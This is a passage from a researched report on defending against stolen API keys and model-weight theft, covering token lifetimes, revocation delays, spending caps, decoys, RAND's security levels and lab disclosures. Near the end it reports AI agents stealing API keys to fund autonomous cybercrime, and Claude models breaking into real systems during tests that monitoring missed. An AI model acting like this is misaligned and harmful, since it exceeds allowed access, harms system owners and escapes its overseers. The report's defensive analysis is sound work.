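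exposure window = min(time to expiry, time to notice + time to revoke + time for the revocation to take effect)

A permanent key never expires, so everything depends on the second term, and noticing usually takes up most of it.

### A one-hour token and a permanent key

If a thief steals a one-hour token at a random moment, the chance that it still works t minutes later is 1 − t/60. The table applies this formula to the timings of actual thefts and tests, nearly all of which involved long-lived credentials. Entro Security measured the first two on cloud keys it had leaked on purpose. Infobae reports the next two, from the pair of stolen keys that Wiz traced. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes personal access tokens that thieves stole in May and others apparently used weeks later to break in and steal data. The last row covers METR's stolen key.

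| What happened | Time after the theft or leak | Chance that a one-hour token still works |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest first attempt on a leaked key | 9 minutes | 85% |
| Average first attempt | 17 minutes | 72% |
| First test of the two traced keys | Within 30 minutes | At least 50% |
| Heavy use of the two traced keys | 4 and 7 days | None |
| Use of tokens stolen in May | Weeks | None |
| End of the theft at METR | 3 weeks | None |

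Most one-hour tokens would still have worked when the thief first tested them, but all would have expired before the heavy use that ran up the bills. Resellers need keys that work for days, so short-lived tokens are poorly suited to resale.

Thieves could respond to short token lifetimes by spending faster. METR's thief used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, roughly $1,200 an hour. The thief who supplied Jet Night ran up about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a one-hour token could cost its owner more than $100,000, so a short lifetime works best with a spending limit on each token.

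### Intruders who can ask for another token

A program gets short-lived tokens from an issuer, and an intruder who controls it can often get them too. The intruder at Railway obtained temporary credentials through a misconfigured identity binding. If an intruder can reach the issuer for A hours and each token lasts L hours, the intruder has access for up to A + L hours. With one-hour tokens, a 26-hour intrusion gives up to 27 hours of access. Cutting the tokens' lifetime to five minutes would reduce that by only 55 minutes.

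Intruders also create their own credentials. Help Net Security reports that some intruders in Google's and Mandiant's cases added accounts to keep their access, and disguised one as an internal tool for optimising bills. Revoking the stolen key does not disable these accounts.

METR faced a similar problem because its attacker had added an SSH key to the researcher's server and could have taken any new API key METR put there. METR revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server and kept a copy of it for the investigation. It also replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop.

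### How long a deleted key keeps working

A large provider checks keys on many servers, and a key's deletion has to reach all of them before the key stops working everywhere. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured this delay for Google's older type of API key, which companies had pasted into public web pages. In each of ten trials, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

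The longest delay was nearly 23 minutes, the shortest nearly 8 and the median about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Failed requests hardly hinder a thief, who can keep resending a request until it reaches a server that still accepts the key. Meanwhile, Google's console showed the owner a message that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

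At the Jet Night supplier's rate, a 16-minute delay would cost about $33,000 and a 23-minute delay about $48,000. Leon sent few requests to avoid burdening Google's servers, and he doesn't know whether sending them faster would have extended the delay.

Other Google credentials stop working much sooner after deletion, in about a minute for newer Gemini keys and about five seconds for service account keys, so the size of Google's network doesn't explain the long delay. Google first closed Leon's report and declined to fix the delay, which it considered a known property of the system. On 22 May 2026 it reopened the report and began treating the problem as a top-priority bug.

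Even a few seconds can be enough for a thief to keep access. Leon cites another researcher's finding that a deleted Amazon key could still create new credentials for about four seconds, and those could outlast the key. He advises companies to assume that a deleted Google key works for another 30 minutes and to watch its use during that time. After that, Google's usage chart is less helpful because it groups requests made with any deleted key under one "unknown" label, so an investigator can't easily tell a thief from a forgotten program that still sends an old key.

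### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. The Mexican firm that usually spent $180 a month on Google's AI services could have set a cap of $1,000 and avoided nearly all of its $82,000 bill. METR had no option to cap spending on the key that was stolen from it.

A spending cap also means that a thief who uses up the allowance stops the owner's programs. Auth0, which sells login software, warns that this outage can cost more than the stolen usage if important processes depend on the model. A company can contain the damage by giving each program its own key and cap, so that a thief who uses up an experiment's allowance doesn't also stop the customer service chatbot.

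A spending cap is also useless if the thief can raise it. TechRadar describes an intruder who signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose the most expensive models. The permission to change limits therefore has to belong to an account that can't be accessed through the program or its key.

### Alerts and false alarms

Usage alerts catch a theft only if it looks different from ordinary work. A test request that costs a fraction of a cent looks ordinary, and so do 14 calls a day. An alert could easily catch the 800,000 calls that followed on the fourth day, but losses would already have begun and would continue until somebody responded. An automatic cutoff may save more money than an alert if the theft happens at night.

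A sensitive alert also produces many false alarms. If a company checks 300 keys once a day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 1,100 false alarms a year. If thieves steal two keys that year and the alerts catch both, only about one alert in 550 is real. The staff will probably stop investigating alerts carefully long before a real one arrives. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 110 a year, but a less sensitive alert may miss a patient thief.

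When METR added its spending alerts, it also tried to remove noisy ones. A research group can also give each experiment its own key and an expected budget, so a large increase in spending on a key whose experiment ended last week is easy to recognize as suspicious.

### Decoy keys

A decoy key looks real but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it suggests a theft. The company can put a different decoy next to the real keys on each laptop, build server or hosting platform, so that it knows where the leak occurred. In the cases Wiz traced, a decoy among the stolen keys would probably have given its owner several days to replace the real ones before the heavy use began.

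Decoy keys cause fewer false alarms than usage alerts, though a curious employee or a security scanner that tests every key it finds can still trigger them. A decoy that hasn't been triggered is only weak evidence that no keys were stolen, because a thief may copy only the keys that look valuable, or may recognise a common type of decoy and leave it alone.

Decoy servers work on the same principle. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that began on 3 October 2026. AI agents looked for exposed model gateways and similar applications, extracted their API keys, and used the keys to pay for more searching. On 5 November the agents sent requests containing their own working records to Amazon servers that imitated such applications. Amazon used the records to notify customers who might be affected, but stressed that the agents had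 not necessarily broken into every target they listed.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gives developers five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for judging their combination of these measures. Each level describes a kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop from stealing the model's weights.

SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 is meant to stop professionals who attack whichever targets are easiest. For SL2, RAND asks for well-enforced passwords, multi-factor authentication and email security. The developer must also keep all copies of the weights on a small number of systems that it controls and monitors. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

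The requirements add up, so a company at SL4 also has to meet those of SL3.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to stop | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Identity | Several people approve sensitive access, and devices identify themselves before joining the network | Secure hardware for every login, and strong random keys | Supervised access for everyone, and no way to recover a lost key |
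| Devices | Dedicated devices for weights, with very frequent updates | Audited hardware that runs only approved software | Strict limits on suppliers, and rigorous inspections |
| Access to weights | Only through software that makes copying harder | Isolated storage, protected GPU memory, output limits set in hardware | A completely isolated network |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

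SL5's rule about lost keys would remove the "break glass" access that some legal and operations staff have, but a developer who loses a key covered by the rule would also lose whatever it encrypts.

Multiple layers of security greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a certain attacker, two layers will both fail 1% of the time, and four will all fail 0.01% of the time. But if all four rely on one identity provider, and the attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over, the overall risk is at least 1%, however many such layers the company adds.

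RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more at each higher level. They argued in particular over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through software that prevents them from copying the files.

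### What laboratories say they have done

AI developers rarely say which of these levels they meet. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, she gave her own estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart, 2025).

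Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes the company's work in some detail. In early April, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using far more autonomous agents than its access controls were designed for.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet fixed criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

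Anthropic says in a post that it cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it, and internal services have to verify each other's identity. These steps fit RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). But Anthropic doesn't name a level in the post or give the number of accounts that still have standing access, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was.

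On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents, but admits that its monitoring work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies.

The office of US Representative Casar took a harsher view in a letter to Anthropic. The first incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic did not start reviewing its test records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's description of its earlier practice partly supports this, because it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact.

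Anthropic plans to have METR review the incidents independently, but the review won't necessarily cover how Anthropic protects its model weights, and outsiders can check little else. The company publishes its security goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but removes some details to avoid helping attackers. Only employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company get the full version. Anthropic says there that it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It hopes and expects that its current measures will remain sufficient, but says it can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers.

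### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's definition of SL3. The company must add any other attackers it expects, so it largely decides for itself whether to prepare for a foreign intelligence service.

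The code's more specific measures include multi-factor authentication, encrypted weights and a record of every device and location that holds them. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers and to fine them, so it can check their claims.

Work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how companies should identify agents, decide what each may do and trace its actions to a responsible person. It asked for comments and imposed no requirements. Britain's NCSC also offers advice rather than rules. It recommends treating a language model as a confusable deputy, which implies giving the model narrow permissions and carefully logging what it does with its tools.

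### How much security slows research

The measures RAND's experts found most controversial were those they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Thiergart supports SL5 but shares some of these concerns. She thinks dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make research prohibitively slow. Government security clearances also take too long, and many of the technical staff aren't US citizens. Leading engineers don't want to move to a remote desert site to work next to a data centre.

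She proposes simplifying the systems instead, because every extra component gives attackers another way in. She also argues that weak security could set a developer back more than strong security would. A rival state could sabotage a training run at a critical moment, and the developer might never catch up. This argument assumes that AI will soon speed up AI research dramatically, which is much less certain than the inconvenience of an isolated network.

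In May 2026, after its first discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It postponed a project on extreme security from May to September because it expected ordinary security improvements to do more good in the meantime. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under such restrictions and run workloads on them to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It gave less attention to the physical protection a real version would need, and it hasn't published the results.

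Anthropic plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from the intended weights, which would help detect a swapped model. Anthropic doesn't describe this work as SL5, but it addresses similar problems.

### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The hardest part is serving customers, because a model that answers the public needs an outside connection. RAND therefore called for new hardware that would hold the weights and let only answers out. A year later, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a developer at SL5 could offer its model to customers at all.

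Some of RAND's experts believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The pessimists may be right about a single, determined attempt. But by RAND's definitions, the states that SL4 is meant to resist can mount a standard operation more than 100 times a year, while the most capable states give top priority to only a handful. A developer that reached SL4 could still lose its weights to a top-priority operation, but the state would have to choose that developer over its other most important targets.
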